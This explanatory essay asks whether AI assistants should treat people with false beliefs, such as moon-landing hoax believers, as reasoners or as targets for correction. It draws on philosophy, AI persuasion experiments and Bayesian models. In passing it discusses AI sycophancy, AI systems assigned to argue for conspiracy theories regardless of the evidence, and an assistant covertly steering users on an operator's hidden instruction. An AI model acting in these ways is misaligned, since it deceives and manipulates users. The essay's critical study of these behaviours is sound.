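# Should AI systems treat people with false beliefs as reasoners or as targets for correction?

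## The two views and the choice an assistant faces

Many people now use conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to look things up and check what they have heard. Some users tell an assistant things that are false, and some of them believe these things firmly and can give reasons for them. How an assistant should answer them depends partly on why people hold false beliefs, which philosophers and psychologists dispute, and partly on how we should treat people who are wrong.

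Suppose a user writes that NASA faked the 1969 moon landing and gives two reasons: the American flag ripples in the pictures although the moon has no wind, and the black sky behind the astronauts has no stars. *Fifty years after Apollo 11, moon landing hoaxes still thrive online* (Funke, 2019) traces the story largely to Bill Kaysing, a former technical writer at a company that built Apollo's rockets, who self-published a book about the supposed hoax in 1976. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kaysing's case already included both reasons. The Independent's *NASA responds to Kim Kardashian spreading wild 1969 moon landing conspiracy theory* reports that Kardashian, a television personality, raised both in October 2025.

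An assistant could answer this user in at least five ways.

- It could agree, or play along without quite endorsing the claim. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.
- It could decline to discuss the subject.
- It could state the correction and leave it there. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, did this when he answered Kardashian on social media: "we've been to the Moon before... 6 times!"
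- It could argue with evidence, taking the two reasons in turn. A telescopic pole holds out the top edge of the flag, and the ripples are creases from four days of packing, as Royal Museums Greenwich explains. The flag does move in the film footage, but only because the astronauts were handling it, and DW, the German broadcaster, adds that it kept swinging for longer than it would on Earth because there was no air to slow it. As for the stars, it was daytime on the moon. A camera set for a brightly lit scene lets in too little light for faint objects to show.
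- It could ask questions: which of the two reasons matters more to the user, where the user came across them, or what a camera set for bright sunlight would make of a night sky.

One reply can mix several of these. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) lists what an AI did when it discussed theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk soon after each event. The AI argued from evidence, urged caution while little was known, asked open-ended questions and referred people to credible sources.

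### Conspiracy theories as the test case

A conspiracy theory explains an event by a secret plot of powerful people, and such a theory can be true. The reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein claimed that the Nixon administration was behind the Watergate break-in. The administration's account contradicted them, but their claim later became the official account. Millson, in *Conspiracy Theories*, uses the case to argue that a definition should leave open whether a theory is true. Millson's own definition is broader and covers any small group that works in secret, which includes people planning a surprise party. Requiring the plotters to be powerful or ill-intentioned excludes the party. Some definitions also require that a better explanation be available, which matches the everyday dismissal "it's just a conspiracy theory". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*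 points out that this requirement excludes Watergate too.

Social scientists have mostly worked with a narrower idea. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) say this is because researchers want to understand unfounded, speculative and harmful beliefs, so they count only those. Studies of "conspiracy belief" are therefore usually about belief in false theories, though not always. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) let participants name their own theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an automated fact-check rated most of them false and a few true. Like those researchers, an assistant may be given a true theory, so it cannot dismiss a claim merely because it involves a plot.

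Conspiracy beliefs became the test case because they seemed the hardest to change. Researchers often use them as the standard example of resistance to evidence, according to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Part of this resistance may come from the way the theories work. *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025), a philosophy essay from Cardiff University, distinguishes two uses of a supposed plot. The plot can explain the event itself, as in any history of Watergate, or it can explain away the evidence against the theory, because the plotters are supposed to have doctored that evidence. For example, a user who hears that a spacecraft photographed the Apollo landing sites in 2009 can answer that NASA would of course produce such photographs. The essay treats explaining away as the suspicious feature of conspiracy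 theories in the ordinary, disparaging sense, but allows that a cover-up could sometimes be the best explanation of the evidence.

Most mistakes are very different from conspiracy beliefs. A user who has the wrong year for a battle will usually accept the correction and move on. Conspiracy beliefs are useful for research because they are the hardest test of the idea that people respond to reasons, but that also makes them a poor guide to how people handle ordinary errors.

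### Two explanations of false belief

On the reasoner view, people mostly reach false beliefs by ordinary, sensible reasoning from the evidence and sources they have. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) compares the believer to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

Levy's book draws on social epistemology, the study of how knowledge depends on other people, trust and institutions. Much of what anyone knows comes from testimony, or what other people say. Hardly anybody has personally checked that the moon landing happened, so people who accept it rely on NASA, teachers and newspapers, while people who reject it rely on other sources. Levy argues that both groups are doing much the same thing, and doing it reasonably. People give more weight to speakers who seem expert, seem to share their values, or are backed up by other speakers. Levy counts these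 cues as real evidence about whom to believe, though they mislead when people without expertise can easily pass for experts.

Levy's main examples are climate change, evolution and vaccines, but Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, read the account as covering conspiracy theories too, and it fits the moon case fairly well. Kaysing's book came out two years after Nixon resigned over Watergate. Mark Fenster, a law professor who has written about conspiracy theories, told Funke that the landing "got swept up in a period of distrust in government". Someone who had just seen the government caught in a lie had some reason to discount its word about Apollo. Someone who knows nothing about camera exposure also has some reason to find the starless sky in the photos odd.

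On the bias-and-contagion view, false beliefs come mainly from biases, psychological needs and exposure, and they spread from person to person like an infection. The evidence for the moon landings, for example, includes photographs, rock samples and scientific data, and anyone with a phone can read about it in minutes. If some people still believe the landings were faked, proponents argue, something other than evidence must sustain that belief. (Levy rejects this argument but thinks it is what persuades most people that believers are irrational.) Costello and colleagues (2024) list several causes that psychologists have proposed: desires for control over one's surroundings, certainty, security and uniqueness, along with loyalty to a group. Timothy Caulfield, who studies misinformation at the University of Alberta, pointed to the allure of "secret knowledge" when the Artemis II flight around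 the moon revived the hoax story in April 2026. He was speaking to the news agency AFP, whose report The Standard published as *Artemis II lunar mission draws flood of conspiracy theories*.

A person who needs a belief has a motive to protect it. They may engage in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach the conclusion they want. A user may be doing this if they immediately accept a stranger's video about the flag but then demand proof of every detail about the telescopic pole.

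The contagion half of the view holds that people pick up claims by encountering them, often many times and from people close to them, without looking for an answer. Then they repeat them. If false beliefs spread this way, it makes sense to ask how many others each believer reaches and how to protect people who have not encountered the claim yet.

Much everyday evidence fits both views. The arguments about the flag and the missing stars have passed from Kaysing's book to present-day social media almost unchanged. This could be a belief spreading like an infection, or people accepting testimony from sources they had some reason to trust. The views differ more clearly over what should happen when the evidence improves. If believers have been relying on bad information, better information from a trusted source should help. If the belief is meeting a need, facts alone should do very little, which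 is the prediction the 2024 experiments set out to test. Both views are about most cases, so a few counterexamples would not refute either.

### Three separate questions

Debates about false belief conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence: what causes the belief, what changes it, and what other people (or an assistant) owe the person who holds it.

The two views above are about what causes false beliefs. Researchers study what changes them by testing interventions and measuring the results. Debunking means giving evidence against a false belief that someone already holds. Prebunking, also called inoculation, means warning people about false claims or misleading techniques before they encounter them. The name "inoculation" comes from the infection picture, yet Levy recommends the method too. In Macquarie University's *New book upends thinking on why people have 'bad beliefs'*,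 Levy advises giving people the facts early, telling them that they will see those facts denied, and pointing out the mistake in the meme they are about to see.

The usual measure of success is a belief score, a person's rating of how sure they are that a claim is true. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, the scale ran from 0 for "definitely false" through 50 for "uncertain" to 100 for "definitely true". A user whose rating of the moon hoax claim falls from 80 to 60 has become less sure but still leans towards believing it. The score does not record why the person's rating changed. A good argument could produce the same 20-point drop as an invented statistic or a wish to end the conversation.

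Because of that gap, experiments on persuasion cannot settle the ethical question of what an assistant owes the person. Respecting people can sometimes mean correcting them without being asked. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support users' control over their own choices, includes messages from a simulated user that contain one piece of misinformation and make no request. The assistant does well if it points out the error, because misinformed people may act against their own goals.

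Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. One person might come to believe in the moon hoax out of loneliness and drop the belief after learning about the telescopic pole. Another might have reasoned carefully from bad sources and still refuse to change their mind, because they also distrust an assistant built by a large company. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) confirms that AI dialogues have lowered conspiracy belief, but this does not show that people formed those beliefs from evidence.

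A view about what causes false beliefs does not settle how to treat the people who hold them either. Levy holds the reasoner view, thinking that believers reason well, yet concludes that society should put less effort into supplying them with facts and more into managing their surroundings, for instance by making it harder for people to look like experts when they are not. Levy calls this epistemic engineering and acknowledges an objection: giving people reasons seems as respectful as one can be, while rearranging the cues around them seems manipulative. Levy replies that the cues are themselves a kind of testimony, so a person who follows them is still responding to evidence.

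The opposite combination is at least as common in ordinary life. A doctor may think that fear is distorting a patient's judgement and still explain the test results, answer questions and give the patient time. People with biases can often follow an argument. They may also be right about the point in dispute, and the person correcting them has biases too.

### Means and aim

Treating someone as a reasoner means offering reasons the person can weigh, check and answer, while remaining open to being wrong. Treating someone as a target means deciding in advance what the person should believe and using whatever means produce that belief. An AI can combine the means of the first with the aim of the second, by using arguments to lead someone to a conclusion that the people instructing it have already chosen.

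The 2024 experiments had this mixed form. The researchers gave the AI each participant's stated reasons and belief score and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant out of the theory. Participants could read the AI's evidence and answer it, but nothing they wrote could change the AI's goal.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one element of the experiment at a time. In one version, they told the AI to inform participants instead of persuading them, though its aim was still not fully open because it had to supply counterarguments. In another, they warned participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In a third, they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which kept the fixed goal but removed the arguments.

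The work on promoting conspiracies makes the same point more starkly. Costello and colleagues asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Participants in both groups saw claims, supporting details and answers to objections. Since the AI argued its assigned side regardless of the evidence, the presence of arguments doesn't prove that anyone is treating the listener as a reasoner.

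The other replies to the moon-landing user are just as ambiguous. Asking questions can be a real attempt to find out what the user thinks, or a way to lead them to an answer the assistant chose at the start. A flat correction can dismiss the user, or it can include a source and invite them to check it.

There is nothing wrong with having a conclusion in mind. A geography teacher decides before the lesson that the pupils should leave believing the Earth is round, but a good teacher would still take up a pupil's awkward question and admit a mistake in the explanation. A practical test for an assistant is whether anything the user could say would change its answer. This openness carries little risk with the moon landing, because the evidence is so strong that the answer is unlikely to change.

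The choice between the two views would have mattered during Watergate. In the summer of 1972, an assistant instructed to talk users out of believing that the Nixon administration was behind the break-in could have cited the administration's denials, answered each user's reasons politely and lowered their belief scores. Every success would have left a user further from the truth. An assistant with the same evidence and no assigned conclusion might also have doubted the claim at first, but it could have changed its answer as the reporting came in.

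## Philosophical arguments over whether believers reason well

Whether someone has reasoned well depends partly on the information they had and partly on what counts as good reasoning. Philosophers disagree about both, and Levy has held both main positions. Levy began *Bad Beliefs* as a book about how people fall short of rationality, but during the pandemic lockdowns came to see people with false beliefs as reasoners and wrote a defence of that view instead.

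### Levy's argument from deference

Levy defines a bad belief as one that conflicts with what the relevant experts think, even though the evidence, or at least the fact that the experts agree, is easy to find. One example is the belief that the moon landings were faked. A bad belief can be true, since all the available evidence might be misleading. The definition also leaves open whether the person who holds the belief has reasoned badly.

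The argument starts from people's dependence on testimony, which extends even to scientists within their own fields. *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (Levy, 2026) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. One subgroup's share of the work took sixty person-years. The other authors could not have repeated it, so they had to take it on trust. People likewise know where and when they were born only because somebody told them.

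Levy next argues that this trust is rational. He separates first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how good the evidence is or how well someone has judged it. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has found a mistake in the arithmetic, but both now have a reason to be less sure. Levy thinks much of what psychologists record as bias is a response to higher-order evidence. In one experiment, 54 percent of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient whose symptoms they had read about. When specialists heard that a scan was already on order, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers blamed bias, because they thought only the symptoms should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is relevant information when specialists disagree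 about what to do.

People can trust bad sources when the signs of a good source mislead them. Philosophers have proposed five signs that might help an outsider recognise an expert: credentials, track record, skill in answering objections, agreement with other experts, and intellectual honesty. Levy argues that all five are unreliable, often because people imitate them. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the layout of the UN panel's reports. The publisher Elsevier worked with drug companies on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. A practised debater can raise objections faster than an honest opponent can answer them. Levy calls this epistemic pollution, and it misleads well-informed people too. Naomi Oreskes co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of industry campaigns against inconvenient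 science. She admits in the book that she once taught students at Dartmouth College a sceptic's refuted arguments about acid rain as one side of a live debate.

So a person with a bad belief may have deferred to sources just as everyone else does, but to worse ones. That seems right, but Levy also claims that bad beliefs do arise this way in central cases, and the argument from deference shows only that they can. Showing how often they do would take evidence about actual believers, and Levy is more guarded on this question in the 2026 essay, allowing that bias and bad intellectual character may play some part. Levy also accepts there that nobody yet has a decisive way to tell motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating, in which people revise their beliefs correctly but start from different levels of trust. Very strange beliefs are an obvious difficulty for the account. Levy answers that most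 people who say in surveys that lizards run the world do not really believe it.

### Crippled epistemology and cognitive infiltration

Other writers had already traced extreme beliefs to the information people have. The political scientist Russell Hardin named this idea in his 2002 essay *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), a newspaper column about the essay, Hardin argued that many extremists, including terrorists, get their information from a few sources that all support what they already think, and that they are not stupid, insane or badly educated. *Rational Fundamentalism*, which builds on Hardin's work, concludes more generally that whether rational thinking leads someone to true beliefs depends largely on conditions outside any individual's control.

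The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule applied the phrase to conspiracy theories, first in a 2008 working paper and then in *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures* (2009). The article opens with polls, including one from August 2004 in which 49 percent of New York City residents said that US officials had known of the September 11 attacks in advance and consciously failed to act. Sunstein and Vermeule think that mental illness cannot explain views this common, and that someone who knows very little about a subject, most of it wrong, may be rational to accept a conspiracy theory about it. This is something close to the reasoner view, but they also think that "cognitive blunders" help the theories spread, along with what people hear from others and concern for their reputations.

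Their remedy fits less well with the reasoner view. Believers are unlikely to accept a rebuttal and may take it as further proof of the plot, so Sunstein and Vermeule recommend "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups. Government agents or their allies would join the groups, online or in person, and raise doubts. The agents could say who they were, but the proposal also allows them to be anonymous or use false identities.

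Covert infiltration treats people as targets even when the infiltrator offers good reasons, because it hides a fact that the listeners would want to weigh. If people sensibly judge a claim by who is making it, as Levy argues, then an agent who poses as a fellow member is faking a cue that members rely on, much as the imitation climate panel did. If the group found out, it would also have discovered a real government conspiracy. An assistant would be in a similar position if it presented itself as neutral while following an operator's secret instruction to steer users away from a theory.

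### Missing voices and discredited voices

The phrase "crippled epistemology" covers two conditions that call for different help. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished them in the 2020 paper *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear some relevant voices, often because their friends happen to read the same things. In an echo chamber, people may hear the other side but have learned to distrust anyone who speaks for it.

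A user in a bubble who thinks the rippling flag proves the Moon landing was a hoax may never have heard of the telescopic pole, and one sentence about it could be enough to change their mind. A user in an echo chamber may already know about the pole but have been told that NASA pays people to mention it. When the assistant mentions the pole, it does what the user's sources said outsiders would do, which gives the user slightly more reason to trust those sources. This is why Nguyen thinks contact with outsiders can strengthen an echo chamber.

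Nguyen argues that someone who grew up in an echo chamber can weigh evidence carefully and still go wrong, because they began by trusting the wrong people. They need to trust different people, and facts alone seldom bring that about. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to Friday dinners.

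An assistant cannot offer that kind of friendship, but it could ask whether the user has heard the usual explanation of the flag and, if so, what they think is wrong with it. A user who hasn't heard the explanation needs to be told it. If the user replies, "That's what they want you to think," the assistant should discuss NASA and why the user trusts whoever gave the warning.

Distrust of official sources can also be deserved. Levy points out that distrust of official health advice is highest among the groups with the worst health, some of which have suffered medical neglect or illegal experiments. Like members of an echo chamber, these people hear official sources and discount them, but their own history gives them a reason to. Levy concludes that institutions that want trust should first become trustworthy.

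### Are conspiracy theories suspect as a class?

The argument so far has assumed that the theories are false. In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher David Coady (2018) criticizes Sunstein and Vermeule for making this assumption and for shifting between meanings of "conspiracy theory". He argues that people assume such theories tend to be false, unjustified and harmful, and then talk as if all of them were. Coady replies that people often conspire and that there is often good reason to think they are doing so, which means many conspiracy theories are true or justified.

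Philosophers who judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence are called particularists. Generalists hold that such theories are suspect as a class. Both sides accept that Watergate happened, but they disagree about whether the fact that something is a conspiracy theory is ever a reason to doubt it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a moderate generalism about conspiracy theories. In the 2022 paper *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry argues that real events usually leave many traces, so investigators who look in the right places can expect to find some. A theory that uses the supposed plot to explain away evidence creates no such expectation, and both missing and contrary evidence fit it. Philosophers call such a theory self-sealing. Boudry adds that anyone can build one around any event, whatever the evidence, by imagining a hidden motive, collecting oddities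 in the official account and treating every objection as part of the cover-up.

Self-sealing theories rest on a mistake about evidence. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Missing evidence can pass this test. Investigators reasonably found an eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in one of Nixon's White House tapes suspicious, because recordings do not normally have such gaps. But there would be no leaked studio footage of the moon landings whether they were real or NASA had faked them and hidden the evidence perfectly, so the lack of footage does not support the hoax theory. At most, a believer can say that it is not strong evidence against a hoax.

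Some evidence is ambiguous in this way, which makes the mistake tempting. The biologist Michael Behe argues for "intelligent design", and his own university department posted a notice disowning the theory. Levy observes that one would expect such a notice if the theory were badly supported, but also if scientists closed ranks against dissenters. An outsider cannot tell which is the case from the notice alone.

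It can also be reasonable to hold on to a theory despite contrary evidence. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, estimated that the Earth and the Sun were far too young for Darwin's theory to be plausible. Darwin's supporters could not refute the estimates but set them aside, and they turned out to be right. Levy thinks they were entitled to do this because the theory was doing so well in its own field. But scientists were just as confident that stomach acid caused ulcers, and the dissenters who blamed bacteria prevailed. The moon hoax theory has had no success that would justify setting so much evidence aside.

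Part of the dispute comes from the use of both broad and narrow definitions of "conspiracy theory". The broad definition includes too many true theories to justify dismissing conspiracy theories in general, while the narrow one is limited to self-sealing theories, which are suspect more or less by definition. Boudry and Napolitano argue for dropping the labels "particularist" and "generalist" for this reason.

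Particularism is the better working rule for an AI assistant. An assistant can usually look up the evidence for a particular theory within seconds, so it has less need than a busy person to save time by dismissing a whole class of theories. It would also repeat a wrong dismissal in thousands of conversations at once. Generalism is still useful because it suggests asking what we would expect to find if a theory were false, and whether we have found it.

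### Intellectual vices

The philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that many people hold false beliefs because of their intellectual character, not just because they were unlucky in their sources. In a 2015 essay, *Bad Thinkers*, Cassam imagines a man called Oliver who believes that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. If someone asks why, Oliver talks about what aircraft impacts can do to tall buildings. Cassam thinks Oliver's character explains the belief better, because Oliver is gullible and careless with evidence and so relies on websites that other people would see through. Cassam's later book, *Vices of the Mind*, develops this into an account of intellectual vices, traits such as closed-mindedness and dogmatism that get in the way of knowledge.

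Everyone has biases, but a vice is a failing of Oliver's in particular, for which others might criticise him. Attributing his belief to a vice also affects how an assistant would answer, since correcting the facts about buildings may do little if they are not what sustains the belief.

Cassam also advises that people who meet such claims should take the arguments seriously, do some research and consult experts where necessary, because a person who merely dismisses an argument loses the right to be confident. His main example is David Irving, a Holocaust denier whose distortions the historian Richard Evans exposed in detail.

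Levy thinks this asks too much. Most readers of Evans cannot check the archives, so they believe Evans largely because they know that other historians agree. In 2019 the writer Naomi Wolf learned during a radio interview that "death recorded", a phrase in Victorian court records, did not mean an execution. Wolf had misread the phrase in a book that grew out of an Oxford doctorate, and a prominent human rights lawyer had made the same mistake. Levy takes this to show how narrow expertise is, and advises ordinary people who meet a dubious argument to move on and leave it to specialists. Levy adds that the people who invent conspiracy theories often have plenty of the supposed virtues. They are open to unpopular ideas, alert to anomalies and tireless in looking for evidence.

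Levy's advice to shrug off dubious arguments works only for people who already trust the right sources. To someone who believes the moon landings were faked, NASA's explanations are the dubious arguments, so a believer who ignores the point about the horizontal pole along the top of the flag is doing what Levy recommends. The advice also suits climate models, which nobody can check at home, better than it suits claims about the moon landings. Anyone can understand how a pole holds out a flag, or photograph a bright object at night and see whether the stars come out.

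Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio dispute a different step. They agree that people depend on one another for knowledge but deny that beliefs simply happen to them. People choose whom to defer to, and identity, character and motives affect the choice. A devout creationist can move to a secular city, or sit through a biology class, without giving up creationism. The creationist knows who the recognised experts are but rejects them because they do not speak for creationist values. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio say the need for uniqueness, a wish to stand out from the majority, can distort the choice. Humility can improve it, because humble people take more notice of what others know.

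This reintroduces motivated reasoning at an earlier stage, when people choose their sources rather than when they weigh the evidence. It also casts doubt on Levy's remedy of making real expertise easier to recognise. If some people reject views because they are official, clearer labels will make it easier for them to identify which views to reject.

Levy can explain some of these cases. People who share our values are less likely to exploit us, so shared values are some evidence that a source is safe to trust, and a creationist who prefers a pastor to a biology teacher may be using that evidence. The need for uniqueness is harder to explain this way, because a wish to stand out is not evidence about whether a source is reliable. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio show that such motives could matter, but they do not show how many believers have them.

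They also offer an alternative to ignoring a strange idea or researching it alone. A person can remember the idea, notice whether it comes up again, and ask someone who might know. Most people probably handle surprising claims roughly this way, and an AI assistant is now one of the places they ask.

### Two meanings of "rational"

Levy's claim that believers are rational could mean that their beliefs respond to evidence, or only that their beliefs are understandable given their surroundings. The book officially makes the first, stronger claim. Levy distinguishes it from "ecological" rationality, which counts any habit as rational if it tends to produce right answers, however it does so. If God made dice a reliable guide to investment, throwing dice to choose investments would be ecologically rational. Deferring to other people is supposed to be rational in the stronger sense, because what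 they say is evidence.

Many of the examples fit both meanings. In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, Levy (2023) says that beliefs respond to subjective evidence, meaning how things look to the believer. A detective who arrests an innocent person because the real criminal planted evidence has both made an understandable mistake and followed the evidence. The two meanings no longer both apply when someone has reason to suspect the evidence but relies on it anyway.

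Levy says that the reasoning of the tourist with the altered map is beyond criticism as long as there are no grounds to suspect tampering. Yet Levy also says in the chapter on pollution that ordinary people know the signs of expertise are often faked, which makes them like tourists who have heard about the pranksters. Levy infers that they may reasonably trust institutions less, which is fair. But trusting NASA less is a reason to be unsure about the moon landing, not to be confident in Kaysing's book. Someone with separate grounds for trusting the book may still be responding to evidence. If they believe the opposite of what NASA says only because they doubt NASA, their belief is understandable, but the evidence does not support it.

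Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio make a similar point with an example from the book. Indigenous American peoples cooked corn with ash, lime or ground shells, which protected them from pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. People elsewhere ate corn without these additions and fell ill. Both groups followed local custom without knowing how it worked. If both were rational, the difference between them was luck, and we learn little about how either group was thinking by calling them rational. Doctors made progress only when they questioned the custom and asked about the mechanism.

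In *Believing badly ain't so bad*, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) finds Levy's main thesis persuasive but thinks he sometimes takes it too far. Levy argues that nudges give people reasons. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a few extra votes, which he explains as voters reasonably following an implicit recommendation. Sullivan-Bissett objects that a place on the ballot carries hardly any information. A diner who takes a friend's calculation of the bill seriously knows that the friend can add, but a voter doesn't know who is supposed to be recommending the first candidate. Sullivan-Bissett also questions whether anything could count against Levy's theory, since even when well-educated readers get things right by thinking hard, he credits the people they defer to.

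One way to test the stronger claim is to see whether readers trust a source less after it fails. In 2003 the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had argued for invading Iraq, wrote that there would be "a credibility problem" if nobody had found weapons of mass destruction within five months. No such weapons were found in that time. Levy uses the case to show that outsiders can occasionally check an expert's record. It also helps distinguish two kinds of reader. Readers whose trust responded to evidence would have trusted Krauthammer less afterwards. If others trusted him as much as before, their loyalty might be understandable, but it was not a response to the evidence. Both kinds of reader surely exist, so the stronger claim is probably true of only some believers. The weaker claim is true of nearly everyone, including people whose motives have led them to badly mistaken beliefs.

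### What each meaning asks of an assistant

If a user's belief responds to evidence, the assistant should improve the user's evidence, including evidence about whom to trust. For the flag, the fact about the pole is enough. For climate change, no layperson can check the models, so it helps to explain why agreement among scientists is evidence. Levy says that a consensus is reliable once every relevant discipline has tested it over a long period, and that the policy response to COVID-19 in 2020 had not been tested this way. In the 2026 essay, Levy treats evolution as settled, the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as very likely, and the cause of consciousness as open. An assistant that marks such differences helps people judge how far to defer to scientists.

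The user also has to decide whether to trust the assistant. Being wary of a product that a large company built and trained is a sensible use of higher-order evidence, and the assistant should not treat it as a sign of poor reasoning. The assistant can admit that it makes mistakes and point to sources that do not depend on it.

If the belief is merely understandable, the user still deserves courtesy, but there is less reason to expect better evidence to change the user's mind, so other methods become tempting. Levy recommends finding messengers who share the audience's values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution. The pastor's view is informative to a listener who responds to evidence, because someone who departs from their own side's usual position probably has strong grounds. If the listener only wants to hear from their own side, the pastor is just an effective way of producing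 the belief. An assistant can honestly quote a real pastor to either listener, but if it pretended to share the user's faith, it would be faking a cue, as the covert infiltrator does.

An assistant seldom knows whether a user is open to reasons, and the same person may be open to them about the flag but not about NASA. Offering reasons to someone who ignores them wastes a few paragraphs. Managing someone who would have listened is worse, because it treats that person with disrespect and loses the chance to hear an objection that might have been right.

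In the 2026 essay, Levy doubts that courses in critical thinking achieve much, but thinks that arguing with other people does. About 10 percent of people solve one well-known logic puzzle alone, and about 70 percent solve it in groups. One reason is that people are poor at finding flaws in arguments for things they already accept. Most people accept as valid the argument that all animals need water, dogs need water, and therefore dogs are animals. They are much better at spotting such flaws when they find the conclusion unbelievable. This is a concession to the bias-and-contagion view, since people examine unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones. It also means that an AI assistant can be useful as the group member who disagrees, which a sycophantic assistant cannot do. Levy adds that such argument works best between people who respect each other as thinkers, and that calling believers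 stupid or irrational is false and counterproductive.

Levy also wants students to learn that experts deserve trust when they report what a self-critical discipline has established. Being able to produce facts and figures or answer every "gotcha" question doesn't earn that trust, since a skilled fraud can do the same. An assistant can produce facts and figures on any subject, and could do so just as fluently for a false claim. If it wins arguments that way, users may learn to trust fluency, which is one of the easiest signs of expertise to fake. It does better to show whose work an answer relies on and how other people have tested that work.

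## Mathematical models of belief and of spread

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be sensible and still trust the wrong sources. Mathematical models make that dispute more exact, because a modeller has to state what each person believes, whom they trust and how they change their mind. Models of a single reasoner mostly use Bayes' rule, and models of how beliefs spread often use equations from the study of infectious disease.

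### Bayes' rule and an official denial

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a person should have in a claim after learning something new. They start with how likely they thought the claim was, multiply by how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true, and divide by how likely the evidence was overall. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

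The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the person's confidence before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, their confidence after seeing it.

Suppose Nadia and Tom each think there is a 70 percent chance that a plot lay behind some event, and then an official report denies it. Nadia thinks the report is independent, so she expects a denial 10 percent of the time if there was a plot and 95 percent of the time if there was not. Her new confidence is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.285), or about 20 percent. Tom thinks the officials are involved, so he expects a denial 95 percent of the time whether or not there was a plot. His new confidence is 0.665 ÷ (0.665 + 0.285), which is still 70 percent.

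If Tom also thinks that innocent officials often ignore rumours, and would issue a denial only 60 percent of the time, the same report raises his confidence to about 79 percent.

| | Chance of a denial if there was a plot | Chance of a denial if there was none | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, who trusts the authors | 10% | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Tom, who expects a denial regardless | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
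| Tom, if innocent officials often stay silent | 95% | 60% | 70% | 79% |

Nadia and Tom both follow the rule perfectly. But following it doesn't show that Tom has any grounds for suspecting the officials, and he would get the same result if he had made the suspicion up. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* (2022) describes people who still thought the 2020 US presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. It concludes that they were reasoning rationally from strongly skewed priors. That may be true in the Bayesian sense, but it is a much weaker claim than Levy's, which is that people have reasonable grounds for trusting the sources they do.

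### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Psychologists call this belief polarisation, and many have treated it as clear evidence of irrationality.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows how the same evidence could push two people's beliefs further apart without any bias. In its example, Alice is 80 percent sure that executions deter crime, and equally sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that when the experts are right, nine studies in ten reach the correct answer. When the experts are wrong, their preconceptions interfere with the research, and a study is equally likely to reach either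 answer. Conflicting results are therefore much more common when the experts are wrong. When Alice sees such results, they suggest to her that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks the experts disagree with her, this supports her own view, and her confidence rises to about 88 percent. Bob holds the opposite opinions, and the same results lower his confidence that executions deter crime from 20 percent to about 12.

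Many people who hold conspiracy theories also think the experts are against them, so they could reason as Alice does. If they do, hearing that researchers disagree about some detail would make them more confident in the theory.

Jern and colleagues also worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, two people who agree on how it depends must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. They can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the evidence, such as the researchers' bias, and they disagree about that other factor. When Jern and colleagues filled in such models with random probabilities, between 5 and 12 percent of the simulated pairs moved apart.

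Jern and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows what the participants in 1979 were thinking. Their models also fail to explain the result of a 1995 study in which people read arguments for and against the official account of John F. Kennedy's assassination. Only those who already had strong opinions moved further apart.

To control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues gave 417 participants an invented medical case. The patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class was more likely, and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. For some, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, so they had good reason to dismiss the result for the rarest disease as an error and become more confident in their first judgment. Among participants who also had to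 say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose tests gave no such reason. Participants who were not asked to compare the tests most often became less confident, even though Bayes' rule implied that they should become more confident.

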